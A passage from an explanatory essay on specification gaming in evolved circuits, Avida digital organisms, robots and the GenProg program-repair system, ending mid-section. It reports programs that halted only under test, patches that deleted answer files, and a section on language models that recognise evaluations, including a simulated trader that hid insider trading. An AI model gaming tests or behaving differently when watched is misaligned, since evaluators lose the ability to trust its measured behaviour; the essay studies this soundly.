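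The logic diagram implied that the circuit could not be doing this. A high input broke the loops in A and B, and every gate in them settled to a fixed value within about 20 nanoseconds and stayed there until the input fell. Yet the output was correct within 200 nanoseconds of that fall, so the circuit had kept some record of the pulse's length while the gates were not changing.

Thompson and Layzell doubted this and looked for hidden activity. The chip's power consumption dropped to its resting level during a pulse. They routed internal signals to the chip's pins one at a time and saw no activity. They built a detector from two spare cells to catch very brief spikes circulating in the loops, and it caught none. A digital simulation of the circuit never reproduced its success. Neither did a copy built from separate chips, which mimicked the original's gates and time delays.

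The evolutionary records were more informative. In the first ancestor that responded to frequency, the output oscillated after each pulse at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor's output always oscillated at the slower rate. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams, and the mutations between them had changed details such as the source of an input that a cell did not use.

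The final circuit still contained this behaviour. When the input fell, part A began to oscillate, and the first 100 nanoseconds of the oscillation varied with the length of the pulse. Parts B and C turned that difference into a steady high or low output. This step depended on exact time delays in the wires leading from A, and all the unconnected cells that mattered lay on or beside those wires. When Thompson and Layzell altered the delays in a simulation of this stage, the effect resembled that of clamping the cells. The cells were fine-tuning the delays, which largely explains why they mattered despite being unconnected, the most mysterious finding of the first paper.

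They could not explain why part A started differently after a long pulse. They guessed that charge slowly built up or drained away somewhere in the chip during the pulse, through parasitic capacitance, the unintended ability of wires and transistors to store charge. They ruled out self-heating and several other candidates but never located the charge. In their survey of the field, *On Evolvable Hardware*, Gordon and Bentley write that some of the mechanisms were still not fully understood after months of analysis.

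Circuits with feedback can behave well for a long time and then change abruptly, which a five-second test during evolution would never reveal. The analysis let Thompson and Layzell argue that this circuit was very unlikely to fail that way, because each high half-cycle of the input reset all the feedback loops.

### How fragile the circuit was

Thompson's measurements show a milder dependence on chip and conditions than the popular story, in which the circuit worked only on one chip, in one laboratory, at one temperature. Lehman and colleagues write that it had evolved to work only in the lab's specific temperature conditions and exploited manufacturing peculiarities of its chip. Even Layzell (1998), in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’*, stated that it failed on another chip or another area of the same chip.

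During evolution the chip's case was at about 31 °C, plus or minus 5 °C, and Thompson found that the circuit worked perfectly across that range. At 31.2 °C the output was steadily high for every tone above 4.5 kHz and steadily low for every tone below 1.6 kHz. Both test tones were well outside the range of frequencies where the output wavered.

He then put a 60-watt light bulb next to the chip, which heated it to 43.0 °C. The output for the 10 kHz tone began dropping to 0 volts for a small fraction of the time. To cool the chip, he opened all the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. At 23.5 °C the fault appeared at the other tone, with brief jumps to 5 volts when the output should have stayed at 0. Temperature changes the speed of the components, and without a clock the circuit had no other reference for time. Heating raised the frequencies it distinguished, and cooling lowered them.

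A range of 10 degrees is narrow for electronics. Layzell puts the usual operating range of commercial chips at around 60 degrees either side of normal. But the circuit's performance declined gradually outside its range, and Thompson thought nobody could reasonably expect more from a circuit never tested at other temperatures.

To test whether location mattered, he loaded the final population into a different 10×10 region of the same chip. The circuit that had been best lost about 7 per cent of its score, but another member of the population came within 0.1 per cent of perfect without any further evolution. After 100 more generations, a fiftieth of the length of the original run, performance was perfect again. When he moved this new population back to the first region, the circuit that had been best there lost some of its score, while another worked perfectly.

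Thompson and Layzell later reported that performance also fell on a second chip of the same model, but did not say by how much. The popular version therefore correctly describes the circuit as dependent on its surroundings but misstates how abruptly it failed.

### Evolving on several chips at once

If a circuit's tolerance matches the range of conditions in which it evolved, evolving it in a wider range should make it more tolerant. Thompson proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips from different manufacturing batches, each at a different temperature and with some variation in the power supply. The chips could run in parallel, so the tests would take no longer than testing on one chip.

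He later tried a smaller version. According to Gordon and Bentley, he took the final population of the original experiment and evolved it further on five chips held at the extremes of the conditions he wanted it to work in. Some robustness evolved in four out of five cases.

Thompson and Layzell then evolved a new discriminator. Lecture slides by Silva and Floriano (2009), *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronic Design*, set out how they scored it. Each candidate ran on four chips at once. On each chip it earned points for the difference between its outputs for the two tones, and lost points if the output switched back and forth during a single tone. The lowest of the four results became its fitness:

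fitness = min(E₁, E₂, E₃, E₄)

where E₁ to E₄ are the scores on the four chips. Under this rule a circuit gains nothing from an effect that exists on only three of them. An average would still have rewarded it. The resulting circuit worked almost perfectly and tolerated changes of temperature.

This experiment also made a 6 MHz clock signal available, and the evolved circuit used it. Gordon and Bentley report that an ordinary digital simulation reproduced this circuit's behaviour exactly, which no simulation had managed for the first one. Because the experiment introduced the four chips and the clock together, it doesn't show which was responsible. The four chips may explain the result, since they made effects that differ from chip to chip a handicap. But the clock alone might have been enough, because it provided a time reference that did not depend on stray charge.

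Requiring evolved circuits to be robust may also exclude useful designs. Layzell accepted that testing on several devices at different temperatures was the only practical way to get reproducible circuits without imposing human design rules, but he worried that it would rule out physical effects worth discovering. His example from conventional engineering was the BC109, a common transistor with a typical gain of 350, though individual ones range from 200 to 800. An engineer who knows the gain of one particular BC109 can build an amplifier around it with two resistors. An amplifier that works with any BC109 needs about four times as many external parts. Thompson's 32-cell circuit may be small partly because it, too, only had to work with the particular parts it used.

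### Attempts to repeat the result

Few researchers could repeat Thompson's experiment, because Xilinx stopped making the chip. Xilinx had fully documented the XC6200 series' bitstream, the file of bits that configures the chip, but later manufacturers kept theirs secret or encrypted them. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) argue that the research ended because researchers lacked a suitable documented chip, and they reject accounts that blame slow evaluations or the difficulty of evolving larger circuits. They could resume the research because other engineers had worked out the bitstream of the Lattice iCE40, a cheap modern chip.

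To see how much nominally identical chips differ, the researchers loaded the same hand-designed oscillator onto four of them. It ran at frequencies from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a spread of nearly 6 per cent. They then evolved an oscillator on one chip and copied it to three others. Two gave no output, and the third oscillated at a completely different frequency. They also heated and refrigerated the original chip, and the circuit recovered both times. When they heated it to 62 °C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude before the output dropped to zero. After refrigeration at 7 °C, the circuit took several minutes to start and worked only as it approached its normal temperature.

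This oscillator was much more fragile than Thompson's discriminator and resembles the popular story more closely. It was also a rather poor oscillator. Fitness was 1 divided by the difference between the target and the number of times the output rose past 2 volts in one second, so it did not depend on how evenly the rises were spaced. The output of the circuit that reached the maximum score stayed high and dipped at irregular intervals, and its measured frequency wandered by as much as 100 Hz from the target. Among other explanations, Whitley and colleagues suggest that a one-second test may be too short to enforce a stable rhythm.

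*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports a direct replication of the tone discriminator on an iCE40 chip, with a set-up that could reconfigure the chip more than 130 times as often per second as previous approaches. Thompson's result was therefore not peculiar to one discontinued product. *Evolution in Materio* describes a looser version that used another physical material instead of an FPGA to separate 100 Hz from 5 kHz. Some attempts failed. Fitness was the percentage of samples on the correct side of a 0.1-volt threshold, so a threshold does not always prevent evolution, though the choice of voltage and the material could both make a difference.

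The main drawback of testing on hardware is still the time it takes. Thompson's 50 circuits and 5,000 generations required about 250,000 evaluations, which at five seconds each would take two weeks of continuous testing, and the whole experiment took him two to three weeks. Fritzsch, Hoffmann and Bogdan (2022), in *Reduction of Bitstream Size for Low-Cost iCE40 FPGAs*, shortened the configuration files of one evolved design by as much as 80 per cent, and calculate that this would save more than 11 hours in an experiment with 250,000 reconfigurations. In a simulation, a researcher could also divide the population among many computers, but Whitley and colleagues could not divide theirs among several chips because the same genotype might score differently on each.

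### The evolved radio

Layzell wanted to analyse circuits more easily than an FPGA allows, since the connections between its components are buried inside the chip. He built the "evolvable motherboard", a board of about 1,500 electronic switches that could connect plug-in components in almost any pattern. Test equipment could reach the connections between these components.

One of Layzell's targets was an oscillator that ran at 25 kHz. Engineers usually set an oscillator's frequency with a capacitor that charges and discharges through a resistor. He supplied ten transistors and no capacitors, hoping that evolution would find another source of timing, as it had in the tone discriminator. Bird and Layzell describe the experiment in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002).

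A random network of transistors hardly ever oscillates, so when Layzell rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of oscillation in preliminary runs, evolution had nothing to select. He therefore added a reward for any output signal, even noise. The final fitness function combined the amplitude of the output, the steadiness of its frequency, and how close that frequency was to the target.

fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

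Here a is the average amplitude, f is the average frequency, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies in the test. The ratio f_min / f_max is 1 if the frequency is constant, and any variation makes it smaller. The last bracket is largest when f equals the target. A circuit with an average frequency of 60 Hz or less was scored on its amplitude a alone, because Layzell did not want to reward hum from the 50 Hz mains supply.

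In each test, the equipment measured the circuit for only 2 milliseconds, enough time for a 25 kHz signal to complete 50 cycles. It first waited 5 milliseconds for the instruments to settle, then took 20 readings 100 microseconds apart.

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1 per cent of the target frequency and with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. Some other circuits also scored highly, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was weak, between 10 and 50 millivolts, and that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. The signals were stable enough over 2 milliseconds to be scored as oscillation.

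The formula shows why such a weak signal could compete. The constant k converts frequency into the measuring circuit's output voltage, which was set to 3 volts at 25 kHz. If amplitude is also in volts, a perfectly steady oscillator at the target frequency with an amplitude of 0.1 volts scores 3.1. A radio signal received at 0.03 volts scores 3.03 if it appears just as steady during the test. Amplitude helped evolution get started, but it made almost no difference once a signal near 25 kHz appeared. The signal only needed to exceed 10 millivolts, the minimum the frequency meter could detect.

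A radio receiver needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The copper tracks printed on the motherboard served as the aerial. The input was a track connected to an open switch, which has a resistance of at least 100 million ohms. In many of the circuits that failed to oscillate, the output voltage rose and stayed up when someone brought a hand close, then fell if the person touched something earthed. This supports the claim about the input. The source of the signals is less certain. Bird and Layzell write that "it seems" the circuits were amplifying radio signals, and they report no trial in which they switched the computers off.

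The radio was an exploit, because the goal was a circuit that generates a 25 kHz signal and these circuits received one from elsewhere. The readings were accurate, but the fitness function did not depend on the signal's source, and the test was too short to reveal how unsteady the signal was. Thompson's discriminator did distinguish the two tones, even on pulses and frequencies he had never used in evolution, so it was a valid solution that worked by surprising and unfamiliar means. A manufacturer who needed thousands of identical copies would have had reason to reject it, but Thompson's aim was to see what evolution could do when free to use the physics of one chip.

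Strange physics is a poor way to tell the two apart, since the physics of Layzell's ten successful oscillators was also strange. Swapping the transistors in one of them for nominally identical ones changed its frequency by as much as 30 per cent. A simulation that included all the expected parasitic capacitance failed to oscillate. The ten circuits still did what Layzell had asked for, which was to generate a signal of the right frequency.

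Bird and Layzell were more interested in the radio as a new sense organ, which evolution had made out of tracks and switches that were there for another purpose. They argue that this is practically impossible in simulation, where the programmer must decide in advance which features of the environment can affect a device. The argument holds for sensors of the outside world, because radio waves can't influence a simulated circuit unless someone has put them into the program. Faulty simulators can still contain effects that their programmers never intended, as Sims's twitching swimmers showed.

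The same openness made it hard to know what a circuit depended on. Some of the evolved oscillators stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, even though the laboratory had good power supplies and filters on the mains. Reloading the same circuit made it work again, whether the iron was on or off, but only if the computer set the switches in the original order. Bird and Layzell suspected that the circuit needed some starting condition, such as a stored charge, that only one switching sequence produced.

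In an earlier experiment, an evolved circuit depended on the oscilloscope used to observe it. Layzell had evolved a NOT gate, which gives a high output for a low input and the reverse, from two transistors. After about 2,500 generations it scored about 133,000 out of a possible 140,000, and its output looked nearly perfect on the screen. The circuit had no connection to the 0-volt line, which it should have needed to work. Current was flowing to 0 volts through the oscilloscope, whose input has a resistance of 10 million ohms, and the gate stopped working when Layzell unplugged the oscilloscope. He later evolved another NOT gate with all ten transistors available, and that one worked without the oscilloscope.

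## Digital organisms that recognised a test, and robots that hid information

Layzell's evolved radio behaved the same way during the test as outside it, so a longer measurement would have exposed the circuit. Charles Ofria, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, faced a harder problem when he used a test to remove certain programs from an evolving population. Programs evolved that behaved differently during the test than outside it.

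### Programs that compete for processor time

Ofria's experiment ran in Avida, a system for studying evolution in which the organisms are short computer programs that copy themselves. *Avida*, by Ofria and Wilke, describes how it works. Each program runs on its own virtual processor, in a language with 26 standard instructions. To reproduce, it requests extra memory, copies itself into the new space one instruction at a time, and splits off the copy as a new organism. Occasionally a copying error writes a random instruction. Any instruction can run in any position, so a mutant never crashes, although it may do nothing useful.

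The population occupies a fixed number of cells. A newborn takes over a cell, and any organism already there dies. By default nothing else kills an organism, so a lineage survives only if its members copy themselves fast enough to keep claiming cells.

Organisms can earn extra processor time by performing tasks. They read numbers from their environment, and the default version of Avida rewards nine logical operations on those numbers. The operation AND, for example, gives a 1 wherever both inputs have a 1, so 1100 and 1010 give 1000. Avida checks only that the output is correct for the inputs and ignores how the program produced it. A correct output raises the organism's merit, which sets the speed of its processor. The organism and its offspring both start with the new merit after the next division. The replication rate is therefore proportional to

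merit / number of instructions executed to make one copy

If an organism needs 400 instructions to copy itself, and a mutation adds 20 more that perform a task and double its merit, it replicates about 1.9 times as fast as before (2 × 400/420).

Organisms have exploited these rewards by guessing at random. Avida's input numbers were originally 16 bits long, and Ofria and Wilke report that guessing often took less time than doing the calculation. The developers lengthened the inputs to 32 bits, which raised the number of possible outputs from 65,536 to about 4.3 billion.

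### The organisms that played dead

Ofria wanted to know how organisms cope with a high mutation rate. One way is to become robust, so that fewer mutations do harm. For example, one organism might make three copies of itself in the time another makes two. If mutations ruin two-thirds of the first organism's copies but only a quarter of the second's, the first has one working copy on average and the second has one and a half, so the slower organism outcompetes the faster one.

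Organisms also do better by performing tasks, which lets them replicate faster, and this makes the effect of robustness hard to see. According to Lehman and colleagues, Ofria tried to stop organisms from evolving faster replication. The system paused at every mutation and ran the new organism by itself, in a separate test environment, to see how fast it copied itself. It deleted any mutant that outpaced its parent and left the others in the population. Replication rates should then have stopped improving.

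Replication rates held steady at first, then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers, and that some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. Among the other organisms, where the inputs varied, they replicated faster than their ancestors had.

Avida's test environment runs an organism until it produces viable offspring or reaches a time limit. The limit is necessary because no general method can tell whether a program will ever copy itself. Avida classifies an organism that reaches the limit as dead. Ofria had no reason to delete dead mutants, which would normally leave no descendants anyway, so his rule removed only the improved ones.

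Lehman and colleagues do not describe the code that recognised the inputs. However, Avida's language has conditional instructions that compare two stored numbers, so a program can follow one path for particular inputs and another path for everything else. An invented example shows how such a path could spread:

| Organism | Replication rate in the population | Replication rate in the test | Outcome |
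|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 1.0 | 1.0 | Already present |
| Mutant that performs a new task | 1.2 | 1.2 | Deleted |
| Mutant that halts on the test inputs | 1.0 | 0 | Stays |
| Descendant of the halting mutant that also performs the task | 1.2 | 0 | Stays |

The halting mutation brings no benefit when it first appears, so it can become common only by chance. Once an organism has it, the test can no longer detect any improvement in its descendants, because both they and their parent score zero. This would explain why the rates stayed flat for a while before rising, although Lehman and colleagues do not record the order in which the mutations occurred.

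The strategy was an exploit, since Ofria's goal was to keep replication rates from improving and his test had become part of selection.

### Getting through a random test by luck

Ofria first tried to fix this by giving the test environment the same random mixture of inputs that organisms met in the population, so that a fixed set of numbers no longer marked the test. This helped, but replication rates still rose. Organisms evolved that used the randomness of their inputs to perform the rewarded tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had an even chance of not performing it during the test and so surviving.

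Losing half of all such mutants sounds like a heavy price, but a lineage pays it once and the benefit compounds. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a mutant has a one-half chance of passing a single test and that its descendants then multiply 20 per cent faster per generation than their rivals. This figure already allows for the times when they skip the task. After *n* generations, the expected size of the mutant's lineage, relative to a rival lineage that started at the same size, is

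0.5 × 1.2ⁿ

| Generations after the test | Expected relative size |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 1.04 |

On average, the mutant's lineage overtakes its rival's after four generations. That average includes the half of these mutants that leave no descendants. Each of the others has a lineage about twice the size of its rival's by the fourth generation.

The calculation holds only if there is a single test. If every generation had to pass again with the same even chance, the lineage would shrink to 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 of its size each time and soon die out. To avoid shrinking, it would need to pass at least 83 per cent of the tests. Ofria's system tested an organism only when a mutation occurred, so an exact copy of a surviving mutant was never tested. The mutation rate therefore affected how well the strategy worked, but Lehman and colleagues do not give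 the rate.

Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and eliminating, during the run, any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. One lucky test result could no longer protect all of an organism's descendants. A lineage could reliably avoid removal only by not replicating faster, as Ofria had intended.

### What the published study contains

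Lehman and colleagues link this episode to a study of high mutation rates that Ofria, Wilke and others published in 2001, but Ofria and Wilke's summary of it describes a different experiment. They let each of 40 strains of digital organisms evolve for another 1,000 generations, once at a low mutation rate and once at a high one, and then made the two versions of each strain compete. The faster replicators won at a low mutation rate, but the slower, more robust version always won when the rate was high enough. They called this effect "survival of the flattest".

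The summary does not mention organisms that halted when tested, or a rule for deleting improved mutants. The published comparison did not need that rule, because it let replication rates evolve freely and then measured which strain won. Its results therefore don't depend on the "playing dead" episode or confirm it.

The story appeared in *Discover* magazine in 2005, 13 years before the 2018 collection. The article describes how Ofria tested each mutant and killed it if the mutation was beneficial. "You'd think that would turn off any further adaptation," he told the magazine. The article dates the experiment to "not long ago", so it may have followed the 2001 study instead of being part of it. In *Digital Life and Evolution*, a post on the technology site Slashdot about the article, a reader called mrivorey wrote that the organisms had avoided being killed "by playing dead". Ofria answered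 readers' questions under the post.

All these versions come from Ofria, and Lehman and colleagues include no replication rates, genomes or number of runs. Readers can check independently that Avida has an isolated test environment that treats a program as dead after a time limit, and that its organisms can respond differently to different numbers. This makes the episode credible, but nobody could use it to estimate how readily such behaviour evolves.

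### Networks that learned the serving order

Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune also left a pattern in a test, in a study of neural networks that forget old skills as they learn new ones. Their simulated animals met a series of objects and had to learn which were food and which were poison by eating them. The researchers randomly changed which objects were edible every generation, so that evolution could not build the answers into the networks.

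Lehman and colleagues report that some networks scored highly with almost no connections or internal neurons. They ignored most of their sensory input, including the signals that identified the objects. This worked because food and poison always alternated, so a network could do well by reversing its response to the last reward.

A network can do this without using any information about what the objects look like. It only has to eat every object except one that comes right after a reward. It eats the first piece of food, receives a reward and skips the next object, which is poison. Skipping brings no reward, so it eats the object after that, which is food. If the series starts with poison, the network makes one mistake and is then correct for the rest of its life.

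The researchers fixed the problem by randomising the order. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes the final experiment. Each animal lives through three years of alternating summers and winters. A season lasts five days and has its own four objects, two nutritious and two poisonous, which the animal meets once a day in random order. Fitness depends on the amount of food eaten minus poison eaten. On the researchers' scale, a perfect animal scores 1.0, and one that eats everything or nothing scores 0.5.

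The new design removes nearly all the benefit of the old trick. Two foods and two poisons can arrive in six possible orders in a day. Across all six, the rule gives the right response to 13 of 24 objects, for a score of about 0.54. It does slightly better than eating everything because, within a day, food is more likely to be followed by poison than by more food. In the main experiment, networks evolved with a penalty for each connection reached a median score of 0.94, and those without the penalty reached 0.78.

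Ellefsen and colleagues multiply 24 possible daily orders by 30 days to get 720 possible orders in a lifetime. Each day's order is independent, so the correct number is 24³⁰, or about 2.5 × 10⁴¹. The error does not affect their results, and the larger number makes it even less likely that a network could benefit from a fixed order.

A network that never learns anything can't forget anything, so it appears to have perfect retention. Many networks without the connection penalty failed to learn in at least one season. To keep these networks from distorting the comparison, the researchers analysed forgetting only in the best network from each of the 50 highest-scoring runs of each type.

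The published paper describes the randomised design but not the networks that exploited alternation. The account of those networks comes from Lehman and colleagues, who include all three researchers. The networks relied on a regularity that held throughout their evaluation and would have lost their skill without it, whereas Ofria's organisms behaved differently in and out of a test.

### Robots that dimmed their lights near food

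Evolved robots have withheld information from each other. *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* describes the experiment by Dario Floreano and colleagues that began this line of work. Small colonies of robots searched for food in an arena that also contained poison, and the two looked alike. Colonies that could signal with light evolved to perform significantly better. Useful signalling is difficult to evolve because signalling and responding are each useless without the other, so either trait can disappear before the other arises.

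Whether the signals helped depended on how the robots were related and what selection rewarded. Colonies of genetically similar robots, selected for group performance, evolved light signals that guided others to food. When Floreano and colleagues selected unrelated robots for individual performance, the robots evolved to light up away from the food. This drew competitors in the wrong direction, and the colonies performed worse.

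Sara Mitri, Floreano and Laurent Keller later studied robots that competed for a single food source. In the first generations, the robots evolved to find the food while emitting blue light more or less at random. Successful robots gathered around the food, which made that area the brightest part of the arena. The light therefore revealed where the food was, even though no robot had evolved to signal, and other robots evolved to head towards the light.

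Space beside the food was limited, so a robot that lit up there attracted rivals for its place. Selection soon favoured robots that emitted less light near food, but the light there never disappeared completely. As it became a less reliable guide to food, other robots gained less by following it, so a robot gained less by hiding its own. Selection against the light eventually became too weak to remove the mutations that restored some of it. The light therefore still gave a little information about where the food was, and robots varied widely in how they signalled.

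The fitness function rewarded each robot for its own feeding, and a robot that kept rivals away from the food fed better, so hiding the food's location was not an exploit. A designer who wanted the whole colony to feed well would have had to select colonies instead of individuals.

### Language models that remark on a test

Researchers who test language models face a problem like Ofria's. They often place a model in an invented situation to see how it behaves. In one test that Dharna and colleagues cite, a model acting as a stock trader in a simulated company traded on inside information and then tried to cover it up. If a model can tell such a scenario from real work, its behaviour in the test may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. In 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 told evaluators during some tests that it thought they were testing it.

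Avida's digital organisms and language models can both behave differently in response to cues that are present in a test and absent outside it. In Avida the cue was a set of numbers. For a language model, it might be an implausible company name or an opportunity to misbehave that seems too convenient.

Very different mechanisms produce this behaviour in Avida organisms and language models. An Avida organism had instructions that halted it when it received certain numbers, but it had no representation of an examiner or of the test's purpose. A language model is trained on human writing about tests, so it can name the test and suggest what the examiner is looking for, even if nobody selected it for passing that particular test.

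The evidence from Ofria's organisms also differs from the evidence from language models. The organisms gave no sign of recognising anything, but their replication changed with the inputs, and changing the inputs weakened the evasion. A language model's remark that it is being tested shows that it can describe its situation, but not that it would have acted differently without the suspicion. A researcher can investigate this by keeping the task the same and varying only the signs that it is a test. If the model's behaviour changes with those signs, they are affecting how it acts.

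## Program repair that passed the tests without fixing the program

Ofria wrote his test to hold evolution back, but in automated program repair, passing the tests is the goal of the search. Programmers keep test suites, which are collections of tests that run a program on chosen inputs and check the results. In 2009 Westley Weimer, ThanhVu Nguyen, Claire Le Goues and Stephanie Forrest introduced GenProg, an evolutionary algorithm that alters a faulty program until it passes its whole test suite.

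Most test suites are written for human programmers, who know what the program is for and are unlikely to delete features it needs, so the tests may not check that those features are still there.

### How GenProg edits a program

*GenProg* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012) explains the method using nullhttpd, a small web server. Visitors can send it data through a POST request, which states how much data will follow. The server did not check that figure, so an attacker who gave a negative length could crash it or take it over.

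The user supplies the source code and two kinds of test. A negative test triggers the bug, in this case by sending the malicious request and checking whether the server is still running. Positive tests, such as a request for an ordinary page, check features that already work.

GenProg first records which statements run in each test. Statements that run only in the negative test are the most likely to contain the bug and get a weight of 1. Those that also run in a positive test get 0.01 or 0, depending on the settings. GenProg never changes a statement that the negative test doesn't reach. It then creates 40 altered copies of the program, favouring statements with high weights. At each chosen statement, it deletes the statement, inserts a copy of another one after it, or swaps it with another, with equal probability.

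GenProg writes no new code, so it takes the second statement from anywhere in the same program. Its designers reasoned that a programmer who forgot a check in one place had probably written it correctly in another. This was true of nullhttpd, where a different function checked the length. The evolved repair sent POST requests through that function.

Fitness depends on the number of tests passed:

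fitness = 1 × (positive tests passed) + 10 × (negative tests passed)

A copy that doesn't compile scores zero. GenProg selects parents by score and applies crossover and further mutations. It stops when a copy passes every test or after ten generations, then removes any change that doesn't affect the test results.

Suppose there are five positive tests and one negative test. The faulty server scores 5 and a complete repair scores 15. A server that ignores every request scores 10, because it survives the attack. It can't end the search because it fails the positive tests, but it has twice the fitness of the faulty server.

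Deletions are also much easier to find than useful insertions. Schulte, Forrest and Weimer count 5,575 statements in nullhttpd in *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code* (2010). Once GenProg has chosen a statement to mutate, the chance of deleting it is 1/3, while the chance of inserting one particular statement after it is 1/3 × 1/5,575.

According to the slides for Weimer's 2013 keynote, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, the first experiments on nullhttpd used five tests, and GenProg "repaired" the server by removing its ability to handle POST requests. With a sixth test, GenProg produced a good repair. The tests in the 2012 paper include both POST requests and requests for ordinary pages.

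### Why an empty list counts as sorted

The best-known GenProg exploit comes from a trial at MIT Lincoln Laboratory on a faulty sorting program. Weimer reports that the tests checked only whether the output was sorted, and that the evolved program always output nothing.

A test of order compares each number with the next and fails if the first is larger. An empty list has no neighbouring numbers to compare, so it can't fail. Suppose the input is 3, 1, 2:

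| Output | In order? | Right length? | Same numbers as the input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| (nothing) | Yes | No | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1, 2, 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Checking the length as well would reject the empty list but still accept 1, 1, 1. A sound test has to check that every value appears as often in the output as in the input:

```
output = sort(input)
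for each i from 1 to length(output) − 1:
    require output[i] ≤ output[i + 1]
for each value v in the input or the output:
    require count(v in output) = count(v in input)
```

With the input 3, 1, 2, an empty output fails the second requirement because it contains none of these numbers. The tester still has to try several inputs, because a program that always printed 1, 2, 3 would pass this test. Weimer notes that more tests also led to a better repair of the sorting program.

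### Deleted answers and sleeping programs

Another exploit arose when Weimer and his colleagues were evolving compiled programs instead of source code. The tests compared your-output.txt with the correct answers in trusted-output.txt. According to Weimer's slide, the evolved fix deleted the trusted file and output nothing.

Lehman and colleagues report that after several generations, many programs suddenly received perfect scores although they were still clearly broken. One candidate had deleted the target files when it ran, and without those files the test gave every candidate in the population a perfect score.

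They cite the 2010 paper by Schulte and colleagues for this story, but the story does not appear in that paper. The paper does describe a setup in which it could happen. The mutation operators had no safety checks, so a mutated program could run arbitrary code. The researchers tested candidates inside a virtual machine to protect the real computer, but this would not have protected any answer files stored inside the virtual machine.

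Sims's creatures exploited faults that were already in the simulator, whereas this program damaged the evaluator, so candidates tested after it also received perfect scores. It gained no advantage over those candidates, so selection need not have favoured deleting files, and a single candidate that did so was enough to make the scores meaningless.

The researchers had limited processor time to catch infinite loops, but the sleeping programs evaded this limit because a program uses almost no processor time while it sleeps. Weimer describes programs that slept forever, as do Lehman and colleagues. Neither says whether these programs also passed their tests, so the programs may have evaded only the time limit. A limit on elapsed time would catch them, and Schulte and colleagues used an eight-second timeout in their experiments.

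Weimer's slides also include a candidate that crashed every time but still passed the tests. When a program ends, Unix returns a number in which some bits show whether it crashed and others show whether it reported success or failure. GenProg's testing software and that of the PHP programming language read these bits differently, so a crash could register as a pass. Other candidates emailed the developers so often that Amazon, whose computers they ran on, sent a warning about spam.

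The slides describe each of these episodes in only a few lines, without code or dates. They are still good evidence that the episodes happened, since Weimer helped create GenProg and had little to gain from describing its failures. He advised anyone writing tests for program repair to ask whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass them.

### What became of the 55 repaired bugs

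GenProg's reputation came from a much larger experiment. In *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues (2012) reported that GenProg had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in real programs for about $8 each. They also published the patches and the testing software, which let other researchers check the claim.

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) applied every patch, reran the original tests and compared the outputs with the correct ones. They then examined each patch that passed.

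| | Bugs | Patches |
|---|---|---|
| Reported as fixed | 55 | 414 |
| Passed the original tests when run properly | 18 | 110 |
| Judged correct | 2 | 5 |

The largest loss came from faulty testing software. For libtiff, a library for handling image files, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program reported no error when it finished, and 137 of the 155 libtiff patches gave wrong output. For PHP, the test script was written in PHP and ran on the patched version of the language. A patch could break the script used to test it, and GenProg's software counted some of the resulting crashes as passes. Weimer had described this confusion two years earlier. GenProg was reported to have fixed 28 PHP bugs, but only five had a patch that actually passed the tests.

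Of the 110 patches that passed, 104 had the same effect as deleting a single statement or block, or inserting one command to leave a function or the program early. Often the only test that used the faulty feature was the one that exposed the bug, so removing the feature made all the tests pass. One libtiff patch removed a faulty check for oversized numbers, which reopened a known security hole that could let a remote attacker run code. A patch to the compression program gzip left it unable to decompress ordinary files.

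Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a repair program that can only remove functionality. It found patches that passed the tests for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct patches for three, compared with GenProg's 18 and two. Kali's three included both bugs that GenProg had fixed correctly. On the 105 bugs, the evolutionary search had achieved no more than trying deletions one by one.

GenProg still did not produce correct patches when it was given better tests. Qi and colleagues corrected the testing software, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and repeated the runs that had produced those patches. The new runs produced 13 patches for two of the bugs, and all 13 were wrong. After Qi and colleagues added a test for each of those two bugs, GenProg produced no patches. By contrast, Lehman and colleagues write that changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviours eventually led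 to properly repaired programs in the cases they describe.

One possible reason is that GenProg could build few correct repairs. Another repair system could generate correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, but GenProg could have built only three of those patches from its deletions, insertions and swaps. The fitness function also gave little guidance, because most of the bugs had only one negative test and the score could not distinguish a nearly fixed program from one that was not fixed at all. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) adds that wrong patches that pass the tests are relatively abundant, so a search that does no better than chance needs information beyond the tests to find a correct one.

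Martin Rinard, one of the four researchers who did the re-examination, had also worked on ClearView, a rival repair system that the paper praises. His connection to ClearView matters less because he and his colleagues supplied a test that each wrong patch fails, so anyone who doubts a verdict can check it.

### Tests kept back from the search

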